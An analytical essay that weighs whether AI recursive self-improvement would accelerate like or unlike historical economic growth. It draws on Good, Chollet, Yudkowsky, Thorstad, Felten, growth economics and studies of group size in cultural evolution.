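# Economic growth as a self-improving process, and whether AI self-improvement would follow the same pattern

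## The comparison and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's output makes the system better at improving itself. People mostly use the phrase for AI systems that help design better AI systems, which then help design the next ones. The definition fits human societies just as well, and they have been improving themselves this way for much longer. People learned from printed books and went on to write better ones, and engineers now design computer chips on computers. The term doesn't imply speed, since such a process can be slow or gradually stop.

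Growth in the United States, which economists usually treat as the leading economy, has not sped up over the past century and a half, although a human society that keeps using its knowledge to find more might be expected to grow faster and faster. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) puts American output per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, after inflation, a nearly seventeen-fold rise at an average of about 2 per cent a year. The Great Depression cut output per person by almost a fifth in four years, but by 1939 the economy had already passed its earlier peak. Growth averaged 2.06 per cent between 1900 and 1950 and 2.16 per cent between 1950 and 2007, though the transistor, the personal computer and the internet all came into wide use in the second period.

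This steadiness is recent, as Jones also stresses. Living standards in Western Europe and the United States only about doubled between the year 1 and 1820, so growth has sped up a great deal over the very long run. Anyone using the human record as a guide to AI therefore has to choose which period to use.

### Good's argument

The best-known reason to expect something faster from machines comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, often dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

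*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives an earlier version of the argument in more detail. Good imagined that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. "A further small percentage increase in cost" would then produce a machine with the latent intelligence of the baby Newton, or better. If that machine were taught how it worked and asked to design a larger and more economical one, science would develop explosively, by which he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed 1978 as the date.

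Good's argument depends heavily on that small percentage. He assumed that going from ordinary to outstanding ability would require little extra, and his argument works only if the later steps also require little. He doesn't state this condition in his famous 1966 passage. If the passage is right, each machine can be better than the one before, but that doesn't determine how much better it will be or how long each step will take.

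The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as a chain of premises, which makes the gap easier to find. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) gives a version in which there will be AI of human level, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step requires the improvements to add up to a large gain, and they might not. For example, the first machine might design a successor that is 10 per cent more capable, the successor might manage a further 5 per cent, the next one 2.5 per cent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine would be better than its designer, as Good required, but none would ever be more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first.

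*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in general form: Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for an input that machines cannot supply. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, had already named the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning roughly how much extra ability a system gains from the ability it puts in. Good considered one obstacle, a ceiling on machine intelligence, and thought it "odds on" that none exists. Even if he is right, falling returns could still stop the explosion.

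### Patterns of growth

Writers on both sides use "accelerating" loosely, and much of their disagreement is about what the word means. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) distinguishes absolute growth from relative growth. In absolute terms, going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 3. In relative terms, it is the same as going from 2 to 4, because both are doublings. An economy that grows by 2 per cent every year adds more dollars each year than the year before, so its growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms. Here, growth always means relative growth, and the terms below are defined on that basis.

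Linear growth adds a constant amount each period, so its percentage rate falls. Steady, or exponential, growth adds a constant percentage each period. In accelerating growth, the percentage rate rises. A finite-time singularity is an extreme case of accelerating growth, in which the mathematical path would reach infinity at a definite date. The table shows all four paths over five periods, each starting at 100 with the same first increase.

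| Pattern | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 20 each period | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
| Steady: adds 20 per cent each period | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 |
| Accelerating: adds 20 per cent, then 25, 30, 35 and 40 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 195 | 263 | 369 |
| Finite-time singularity at period 6 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 600 |

The bottom row divides 100 by the share of the six periods that is still left, so it is 600 at period 5, when a sixth remains, and has no finite value at period 6. The row above it stays finite however long it runs. At period 3, an observer would have seen 195 in that row and 200 in the bottom one, and with ordinary noise in the data could not have told the two paths apart. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, emphasises this difference. In a common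 equation used to model AI self-improvement, every path that is faster than exponential has a singularity, while other, equally respectable equations give acceleration without one.

A model can reach infinity in finite time if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Chalmers retells an argument for this by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This result requires the generation time, the time that one turn of the loop takes, to keep shrinking toward zero. That is physically impossible, so the Forethought paper treats a singularity as a sign that the model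 must break down at some earlier date. Its author is not sure that anyone in the field believes growth would actually become infinite. Thorstad gives an example of such a breakdown from population growth. World population had been growing at an accelerating rate, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026.

Steady growth can still be fast. By Thorstad's figures, a quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, but one that doubles every two years takes twenty. A model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which has a singularity, reaches the same multiple in 17.9 months and infinity at 18. A successful argument that AI will improve at a steady rate would rule out Bostrom's path but not a thousandfold improvement in twenty years.

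If an AI company buys three times as many chips every year, its progress may speed up solely because of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which is accelerating growth that continues while everything from outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers and the supply of chips, is held fixed. Good predicted this kind of acceleration.

### Elasticity and total factor productivity

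The row of the table that a self-improving process follows depends on an elasticity. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. If 1 per cent more fertiliser gives 0.3 per cent more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.3.

For a technology that helps to improve itself, the relevant elasticity is that of the pace of improvement with respect to the level already reached. In the linear row it is 0, since the process adds 20 whatever the level. In the steady row it is 1, so doubling the level doubles the pace. In the singularity row it is 2, so doubling the level quadruples the pace. Cunningham and colleagues give the general rule that, with outside inputs fixed, the growth rate falls over time if the elasticity is below 1, rises if it is above 1, and stays steady only if it is exactly 1, which they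 call a knife-edge. They add that the elasticity can change, so a process may accelerate for a while and then stop.

The knife-edge makes the American record even more surprising. A self-improving loop with no outside input would be unlikely to hit exactly 1 and stay there for 150 years. Something outside the loop, such as a growing number of researchers, probably helped determine the growth rate.

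The returns to research are a related elasticity, the percentage by which the level of technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. If effort grew by 4 per cent a year over a long period and technology grew by 2 per cent a year, the returns would be one half.

Economists cannot observe technology directly, so to estimate anything of this kind for a whole economy they measure it by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery keeps the same staff, with the same training, and the same ovens, but bakes 3 per cent more bread than last year, its total factor productivity has risen by 3 per cent, whatever the cause. For a whole economy, economists take the growth of output, subtract what extra machines and better-educated workers can explain, and call the remainder productivity growth. On Jones's figures for American private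 business, output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent a year between 1948 and 2013, and this remainder accounted for 2.0 percentage points of that.

Total factor productivity is an awkward stand-in for knowledge because, in Jones's equation, it is the stock of knowledge multiplied by every other unmeasured influence on output, including how well an economy uses its workers and machines. An earlier economist called it the measure of our ignorance. Its growth dropped from 3.2 per cent a year in 1948–1973 to 0.8 per cent in 1973–1990, for reasons that economists still dispute. That drop is weak evidence that the rate of discovery fell by three quarters, since the other influences may have changed too.

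### Four things that might grow

People debating AI and growth conflate four quantities. Scientific knowledge is what people have found out about the world and about how to make things. It has no natural unit, and growth models represent it with a letter, usually A. Economic output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces. AI capability is what AI systems can do. Researchers track it with measures such as the length of the tasks a system can complete, or an index that combines many tests. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the common measures have flaws.

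Algorithmic efficiency is the narrowest of the four and the easiest to define. It is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability, so if a new training method reaches last year's level with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Estimates of the yearly gain still differ. Those they collect for pretraining, the long first phase of training, range from 1.5 times in small models to three times, and one estimate for the whole process of making a model is tenfold.

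Growth in one of these need not carry over to the next. Efficiency could accelerate while capability did not, for instance if there were a hard ceiling on what models can do and better algorithms only made it cheaper to reach. Many formal models of AI self-improvement track efficiency because it is easier to measure, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that, strictly speaking, they describe an efficiency explosion. Cheaper AI means more machine researchers for the same money, but each is no cleverer than before, whereas Good was writing about cleverer machines.

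Capability can also rise without a matching rise in output. The loop in AI research requires only the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think these may advance faster than the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster but can't check most other work as quickly. A milder case of this has already happened with computer hardware. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but that nobody is 100 million times more productive. At 2 per cent a year, income per person rises about 2.7-fold in fifty years.

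The comparison between human history and AI therefore has a weakness, because it involves three different quantities. The 2 per cent figure describes growth in output per person, Good's claim concerns machine capability, and the best measurements concern algorithmic efficiency, which has been growing by 50 per cent a year even on the lowest of the estimates above. Steady growth in output per person is evidence about the other two only if someone can show that the same forces govern all three.

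In slides for a talk on his essay, Jones sets out two scenarios that correspond to the main interpretations of past economic growth. One interpretation is that 150 years of inventions that helped produce further inventions did not speed up growth, so AI that improves AI should also be expected to progress steadily. The AI researcher François Chollet has defended a version of this view. The other interpretation is that growth stayed steady because people had to do the research, so machines that could take over that work would remove the limit.

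## The argument that civilisation is already a self-improving system

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, has argued since 2012 that science already works like a self-improving AI. Scientific progress has not become explosive, so he sees no reason to expect explosive progress from a self-improving loop of AI systems.

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argues that scientific progress has been linear even though the effort put into science kept multiplying. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every fifty years between 1500 and 1900, then grew about tenfold in fifty years during the twentieth century. Yet he judges that physics may have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940.

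His explanation is that people who enter a field early take the discoveries that are both important and easy. He writes that nobody in information theory will ever match the 1948 paper that founded the field.

### Two models of discovery

Chollet built a small simulation to show how this might work. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has an impact and a required effort, both random numbers between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort for a whole career. Each picks the remaining discoveries that give the largest total impact within that limit. Over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246.

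Chollet argues that science gets exponentially harder, which cancels out the exponential growth in the number of scientists and makes progress linear.

His own averages don't fit exponential decay well. Exponential decay means a fall by the same factor each time, so the average after 801 and 310 should be 120, but the simulation gave 246. A slower decline fits much better, with total impact growing as the square root of the number of researchers.

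| Researcher | Impact in the simulation | Impact under exponential decay | Total in the simulation | Total under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 801 | 801 | 801 | 801 |
| Second | 310 | 310 | 1,111 | 1,133 |
| Third | 246 | 120 | 1,357 | 1,387 |

The square root comes from the way Chollet drew the discoveries. If researchers become willing to spend twice as much effort for a given impact, they find twice as many discoveries worth making, and these take twice as much effort each on average. Four times the total effort therefore produces twice the total impact. This relationship holds until researchers have used up about two thirds of the impact in the pool.

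In the terms defined earlier, the returns to research are one half. If the number of researchers doubles each period, the square-root rule makes total impact grow by about 41 per cent per period. Growth continues at that rate until the pool runs low, then slows and stops. Progress would be linear, as Chollet claims, only if the decay were faster than in his simulation.

The second model replaces the researchers with a single AI that studies AI and builds each finding into itself. The more it has learned in total, the faster it works, but each discovery is worth less than the last by a fixed factor. Suppose each is worth half as much as the one before. As in the earlier example of machines with halving gains, the total has a ceiling, so the AI can never work more than twice as fast as it did after its first discovery. It eventually makes discoveries at an almost constant rate, but its progress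 falls towards zero because their value keeps halving. Chollet allows that progress might look exponential near the start, and that an AI with exponentially growing computing power could keep up linear progress.

The collapse to zero follows from the fixed factor. Under the square-root rule, an AI that has doubled its knowledge works twice as fast, but each unit of work yields half as much. Its knowledge therefore grows linearly until the pool runs low, which is still not an explosion. Chollet grants that with an infinite pool, progress would be proportional to effort. An AI whose effort grew in line with its knowledge would then improve exponentially, or faster than exponentially if the returns were higher still.

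The models show how falling returns could prevent an explosion, but not how fast returns actually fall. Chollet says he chose uniform random numbers because he had no data, and he tells readers to treat the model as something they found on a random blog. He also acknowledges that new fields keep opening up, as happened after the invention of the transistor. He argues that researchers draw these openings from a finite pool too, with the same falling returns, but this again assumes the point in dispute.

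### Yudkowsky's reply

In 2017 Chollet published a second essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which argues from the nature of intelligence instead of from a model. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded.

In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet argues that people's ability to solve problems lies mostly in external tools such as books, mathematics and computers. In his view, the brain is one part of a system that has long been improving itself, and better brains will join that system as earlier tools did, without changing its character. He adds that brains were never a significant bottleneck in the design of AI.

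Yudkowsky tests this last claim by imagining AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but whose computers run at normal speed. They would have to rely on smaller experiments that finish sooner, so their progress would not be a thousand times faster. He guesses that it might be fifty times faster, whereas Chollet would have to believe that it would barely speed up.

Chollet has since given another reason to expect little from better brains. In a recent post, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into ideas that work in new situations. He compares improving this ratio to making a ball rounder; once it is nearly round, there is little left to gain. Towell, who quotes and disputes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, takes him to mean that human intelligence is already near the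 bound. Machines would still have advantages in speed, working memory and recall, but Chollet thinks people can mostly get those from tools as well.

Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables but can't help anyone think about more than a handful of them at once. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem people had worked on for decades with supercomputers. He thinks AlphaFold succeeded because it could handle thousands of interacting parts together. Even if Chollet is right about the bound, it limits only how good each researcher can be. A company could still run very many fast copies of a machine about as clever as a good scientist.

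Yudkowsky responds to the claim that the loop is an old one by arguing that loops differ enormously in speed. If recursive self-improvement means any process whose results feed back into it, it is common, and the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb is one example. An observer could not learn how fast a bomb explodes by studying other such loops, such as a growing investment.

Another difference is who does the improving. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the materials for new track. Most technology has developed this way. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor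 by itself. According to the essay, this has never happened, even with people, who pass on knowledge to their children but don't design better brains for them. Chollet's historical examples are all of weak recursion. They are enough to refute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from self-improvement alone, but they are poor evidence about a loop that no longer has to wait for people.

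### Bottlenecks

Chollet also argues that when one part of a system improves, other parts start to hold it back, and rival processes arise to counteract the improvement. Around 2019, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (AI Podcast Clips, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*), he gave the example of a device that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating harder. Air resistance would limit its speed, and in a vacuum the speed of light would. In science, he thinks the resistance comes from the years of study that new researchers need, the effort of keeping up with one another's work, and the rising cost of experiments. He called this an intuition and said he wasn't trying to prove anything.

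Yudkowsky replies that people notice bottlenecks and find ways around them, which is why the world economy did not stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat. He accepts that physical limits exist but thinks they are very far away. He also points out that some of what slows science is peculiar to people, because every new human has to learn everything from the beginning, while an AI system could copy what another one knows.

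That reply works well for training, but copying does not make a particle accelerator cheaper, and a large population of AI researchers would still have to coordinate. The computer scientist Narayanan suggested in September 2026 that coordination might even get worse in one respect. He describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers produce more while science as a whole slows down. He thinks AI could aggravate it, because researchers who use similar models develop similar ideas, but he adds that it is probably too early to tell whether this will affect AI companies. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, takes a position close to Chollet's, that AI self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

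### Evidence from games

Yudkowsky's best example of a machine overtaking civilisation is the board game Go. People had built up knowledge of the game over many generations, and even a very talented player who had to reinvent it alone could not have beaten a professional. The program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and surpassed all human players in three days. Yudkowsky asks why a later system could not do the same with human skill at reasoning or science.

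The likely answer is feedback. A game of Go has exact rules, costs almost nothing to play on a computer, and ends with a clear winner. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an AI system can potentially make billions of attempts in a game-like environment, but not at real-world tasks. A biologist may wait months for one ambiguous result. AI research falls between Go and biology, since code is quick to check but the value of a research direction is not.

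Human engineers designed AlphaGo Zero with the help of decades of computer science, so Chollet could fairly count it as a product of civilisation's existing self-improvement. Yudkowsky says that nothing he would call a self-improving AI contributed to the rapid progress at Go. The example still shows that people can work on a problem for a long time without coming anywhere near the limit of what is possible.

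Another game supports Yudkowsky's view that human minds combine badly. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes this to the slowness of human speech, which lets only a little of what each person knows reach the others. If he is right, AI systems that exchange information directly could combine the same number of minds much more effectively. But one game played by volunteers is weak evidence about laboratories and scientific fields, where people have had much longer to learn to work together.

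### What counts as linear

Chollet's 2017 essay claims that recursively self-improving systems in general, not only science, cannot achieve exponential progress in practice and tend to improve linearly or level off. Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world output refutes this on almost any timescale. His reply succeeds against the general claim. One of Chollet's own examples of a self-improving system, personal investing, also contradicts it, because money at compound interest grows exponentially.

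Yudkowsky broadly concedes, however, that scientific progress has been linear in recent history, which he blames on "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot". He also thinks physics may be running out of discoveries. Linear progress in science is consistent with his point about output, because the economy can still grow exponentially if every scientific advance of a given size raises output by the same percentage.

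Whether progress is linear therefore depends on the unit, and science has no agreed unit. Chollet later added a note to his 2012 essay citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as data for his hypothesis. As he described it in the AI Podcast Clips interview, experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years, and the total significance per period was roughly flat. But if the experts rated each tenfold improvement in the precision of a measurement as equally significant, the same total every decade would mean that precision was growing exponentially.

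Chollet suggested in the same interview that researchers expect linear progress and adjust their spending to get it. When they invest less, easy discoveries build up and someone then makes them. If he is right, progress is linear partly because of how much people have chosen to spend, and an AI company that wanted faster progress could spend more.

Computer chess shows the problem with units more exactly. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the time. The ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while their computing power grew exponentially and their algorithms improved at a similar exponential pace. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, sees this as a case of exponential inputs bringing only linear results, as he wrote in a 2018 post for the university's Center for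 Information Technology Policy.

A 64 per cent chance of winning means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A program that gains 1,000 points on an equal opponent has odds of more than 300 to 1 in its favour. The straight line in ratings is therefore an exponential curve in the odds of winning, and neither unit is right for every purpose.

Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. A machine's skill at design would then rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence, so each doubling of intelligence would add the same fixed amount of skill. Suppose that this skill lets a machine with an intelligence of 16 improve by 4 units a year. A machine with an intelligence of 256, sixteen times higher, would improve by only 8 units a year. Annual growth would fall from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent. Over a long time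 T, intelligence would grow roughly as T multiplied by the logarithm of T, which is barely faster than linear.

This calculation assumes that a given amount of design skill adds a fixed number of units each year. It might add a fixed percentage instead, because an algorithm that saves a tenth of the computing time saves more on a larger system. If the machine with an intelligence of 16 improved by 4 per cent a year, the one with 256 would improve by 8 per cent, and growth would accelerate. The chess data don't show which assumption is right, so logarithmic returns could lead to either almost linear growth or acceleration. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design is like chess, though he doesn't claim to know. He bases this view on the theory of how far extra computing power helps with harder problems, and says that people who predict an explosion must show otherwise.

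### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the same side and argues the point at much greater length. He attacks the hypothesis that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down first.

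He argues that good ideas run out, comparing research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the deeper and shrewder ones. He also argues that a single obstacle can hold up an entire process. If nine tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest do not change, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Physical limits also matter, since the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He doubts that intelligence keeps pace with hardware, just as Jones observed that productivity has not. The number of transistors in a top circuit rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. He cites findings that exponential increases in computing power brought linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling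 of oil reservoirs.

Thorstad then examines two arguments on the other side. Chalmers had proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As support, he suggested that a fairly small advantage in ability over the average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, whereas Chalmers needs the relationship to hold through many rounds of improvement. He adds that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed what he did.

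The other argument, Bostrom's, produces the 18-month singularity described earlier. Bostrom calculates the pace of progress by dividing the design effort that goes into AI by the difficulty of each improvement. If effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and difficulty stays the same, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets a singularity by assuming that difficulty also falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling the intelligence quadruples the pace. In support, he asks readers to suppose that AI has been doubling in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant effort, broadly in line with Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, because research on chips became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. With that correction, Bostrom's formula would not give even exponential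 growth.

These criticisms seriously weaken the two arguments, but they don't make a strong case that acceleration won't happen. Thorstad himself notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity. In those models, the outcome depends on whether machine effort grows fast enough to make up for it, which can't be settled by the pond analogy. Physical limits guarantee that growth will end at some point, but that point may be far beyond human ability. Even if bottlenecks kept an AI from ever doing more than ten years of research in one, it would still change the world a great deal. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of ignoring this "bounded, therefore harmless". Acceleration also looks less extraordinary when compared with the very long run of human history than with the past 150 years.

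Thorstad and Yudkowsky still disagree about why research gets harder. Thorstad considers the objection that only human researchers suffer from falling productivity, and he grants it "a sliver of truth", because people struggle to master a growing stock of knowledge and machines would not. But he thinks research gets harder mainly because the easy discoveries have already been made, which would slow machines too. Yudkowsky blames the researchers and their institutions, so he expects machines to avoid most of the slowdown. The overall record of science fits both explanations, because every researcher in it was human.

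## Evidence that progress comes from groups and institutions

No individual could design a modern AI system alone, yet Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with individual people. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of one individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things such as technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved considerably. Jebari and Lundborg add that people differ more in techne than in intelligence, and infer that machines would probably take a prolonged period to overtake human techne. If progress depends on techne, a machine slightly cleverer than one engineer has no great advantage. It would have to outdo a whole research community, or many copies of it would have to form one.

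### Group size and complex skills

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has worked out in detail how a group might matter. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, assumes that every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Copies also vary, with a spread β, so now and then a lucky or inventive learner surpasses the original and becomes the person whom the next generation copies. For a group of N learners, the average change in skill per generation is

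−α + β(0.58 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that β is 1 and that α is 5, a hard skill. A group of 50 loses about half a unit of skill in each generation, a group of 100 gains about 0.2, and a group of 10,000 gains 4.8. The break-even point is about 83 people. For an easier skill, with α at 2, a handful of people is enough. Small groups can therefore keep simple skills while they lose complex ones. The returns to size also fall steeply, because each doubling of the group adds the same 0.69 units, whether it goes from 100 people to 200 or from one million to two.

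Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Henrich attributes the loss to isolation, which left too few people learning from one another.

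Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject this reading in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians certainly stopped making, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians still made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. Henrich himself writes that the Tasmanians lost or never developed the other missing tools. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a shrinking group forgets its most complex skills.

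The critics also object to the copying rule, because children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that group size would make no difference only if children learned from nobody else. If learners copy the best person a tenth of the time, skill in the model changes a tenth as fast, but the break-even point stays the same. Field studies suggest that people look beyond their parents for difficult skills. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, boys learn elephant hunting from great hunters.

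Islands allow a cleaner test than continents, because fewer outsiders bring in tools. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact, counting working parts as well as tools. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the example of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which scored 1, and a baited crab trap, which scored 16. Islands with small populations had less complicated tools. Ten is a small sample, but *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard and colleagues, 2013) found the same relationship in about 40 farming and herding groups, after allowing for how risky their food supply was.

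Vaesen and colleagues count eight adequate tests of the idea, and only those two support it. The other six found no effect of population after controlling for other influences, and in most of them the risk of food shortage predicted complexity better. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies used census figures, while the theory is about how many people share information. That is a fair reading of the theory, but it makes the theory hard to refute until someone measures information sharing separately. Larger societies also have more specialists, which could account for complex tools even if group size had no direct effect on learning.

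### Laboratory groups

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers decide who can learn from whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues ran the best-known one, in which 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net, then had 15 rounds to draw them. The net was harder to draw but earned a higher reward. Larger groups improved their designs more often, and small groups were much more likely to lose the net design for good and fall back on the arrowhead. However, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse.

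The results of other experiments also conflict. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which participants passed skills such as tying complex knots along a chain. Learners who could watch five predecessors did markedly better over the generations than learners who could watch only one. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay and colleagues, 2019) reports the reverse for paper planes. Planes flew further over the generations when each builder saw one earlier plane, but didn't improve when builders saw two or four. The larger groups had produced better planes to copy, but builders may have had too many designs to keep in mind.

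*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports an experiment with people and software agents in which groups made more complex virtual artefacts than any isolated individual could make in the same time. Groups did best when they were large, learning from others was easy, and only some members were in contact with each other. A plausible reason for the last condition is that people who all see the same leading design soon stop exploring alternatives. If so, a larger group helps only when its members can learn what others have found and still try different things. Such experiments are short games, mostly with students, so they can show that this mechanism works but not how much of human history it explains.

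If the mechanism operates in history, it forms a loop in which better technology feeds more people, and more people invent more technology. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) argues that this feedback should put societies on a stable growth path. The economist Michael Kremer tested a similar idea by comparing regions that the sea had separated.

### The burden of knowledge

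As knowledge accumulates, new researchers have to learn more before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, whose growth figures appear above) called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. Researchers can respond by studying longer or by mastering a narrower field. Narrow specialists need one another's expertise, so teams grow.

Jones looked for all three effects in American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors became less likely to move between fields, and teams grew by about 17 per cent per decade. In fields where new patents built on a deeper stock of earlier ones, inventors were more specialised and teams were larger, but inventors did not start later. In his model, they do not start later because people would avoid a field that required extra years of study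 for the same pay.

Science shows the same trend towards teams. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi reported in 2007 that the average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. The burden of knowledge may not be the only cause. Email and cheap flights make it easier to work together and expensive equipment makes it necessary, but these don't explain why inventors start later.

Teams need time to coordinate. A team of four has 6 pairs of people who might have to talk, and a team of forty has 780. Organisations avoid most of those conversations by adding managers and dividing up the work, but then important information may not reach the person who needs it.

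This evidence partly supports Yudkowsky in his disagreement with Thorstad about why research gets harder, since years of training and narrow expertise are limits of people and not of nature. But Jones's figures don't show how much of the slowdown comes from these limits and how much from the easy discoveries having already been made, so Thorstad's explanation could still account for most of it.

### Mokyr on institutions

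The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, attributes modern growth to changes in how people stored, shared and tested knowledge. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to make or do something. For most of history, people used techniques without knowing why they worked, so they could improve them only by trial and error, and progress tended to peter out. Mokyr gives the example of canned food. Nicolas Appert preserved food by heating it in sealed containers in the early nineteenth century, but nobody could explain why it kept until Louis Pasteur's work on microbes decades later. Researchers did not work out reliable heating times and temperatures until the 1890s.

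In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr describes the institutions that widened this understanding. From the sixteenth century, scholars across Europe corresponded in a network they called the Republic of Letters. They earned reputations by publishing discoveries, which others could then use, and by finding mistakes in one another's work. Europe's division into rival states helped, because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory and still reach the same readers. In the eighteenth century, learned societies, encyclopaedias and cheaper books made it easier for craftsmen and manufacturers to find what scholars already knew.

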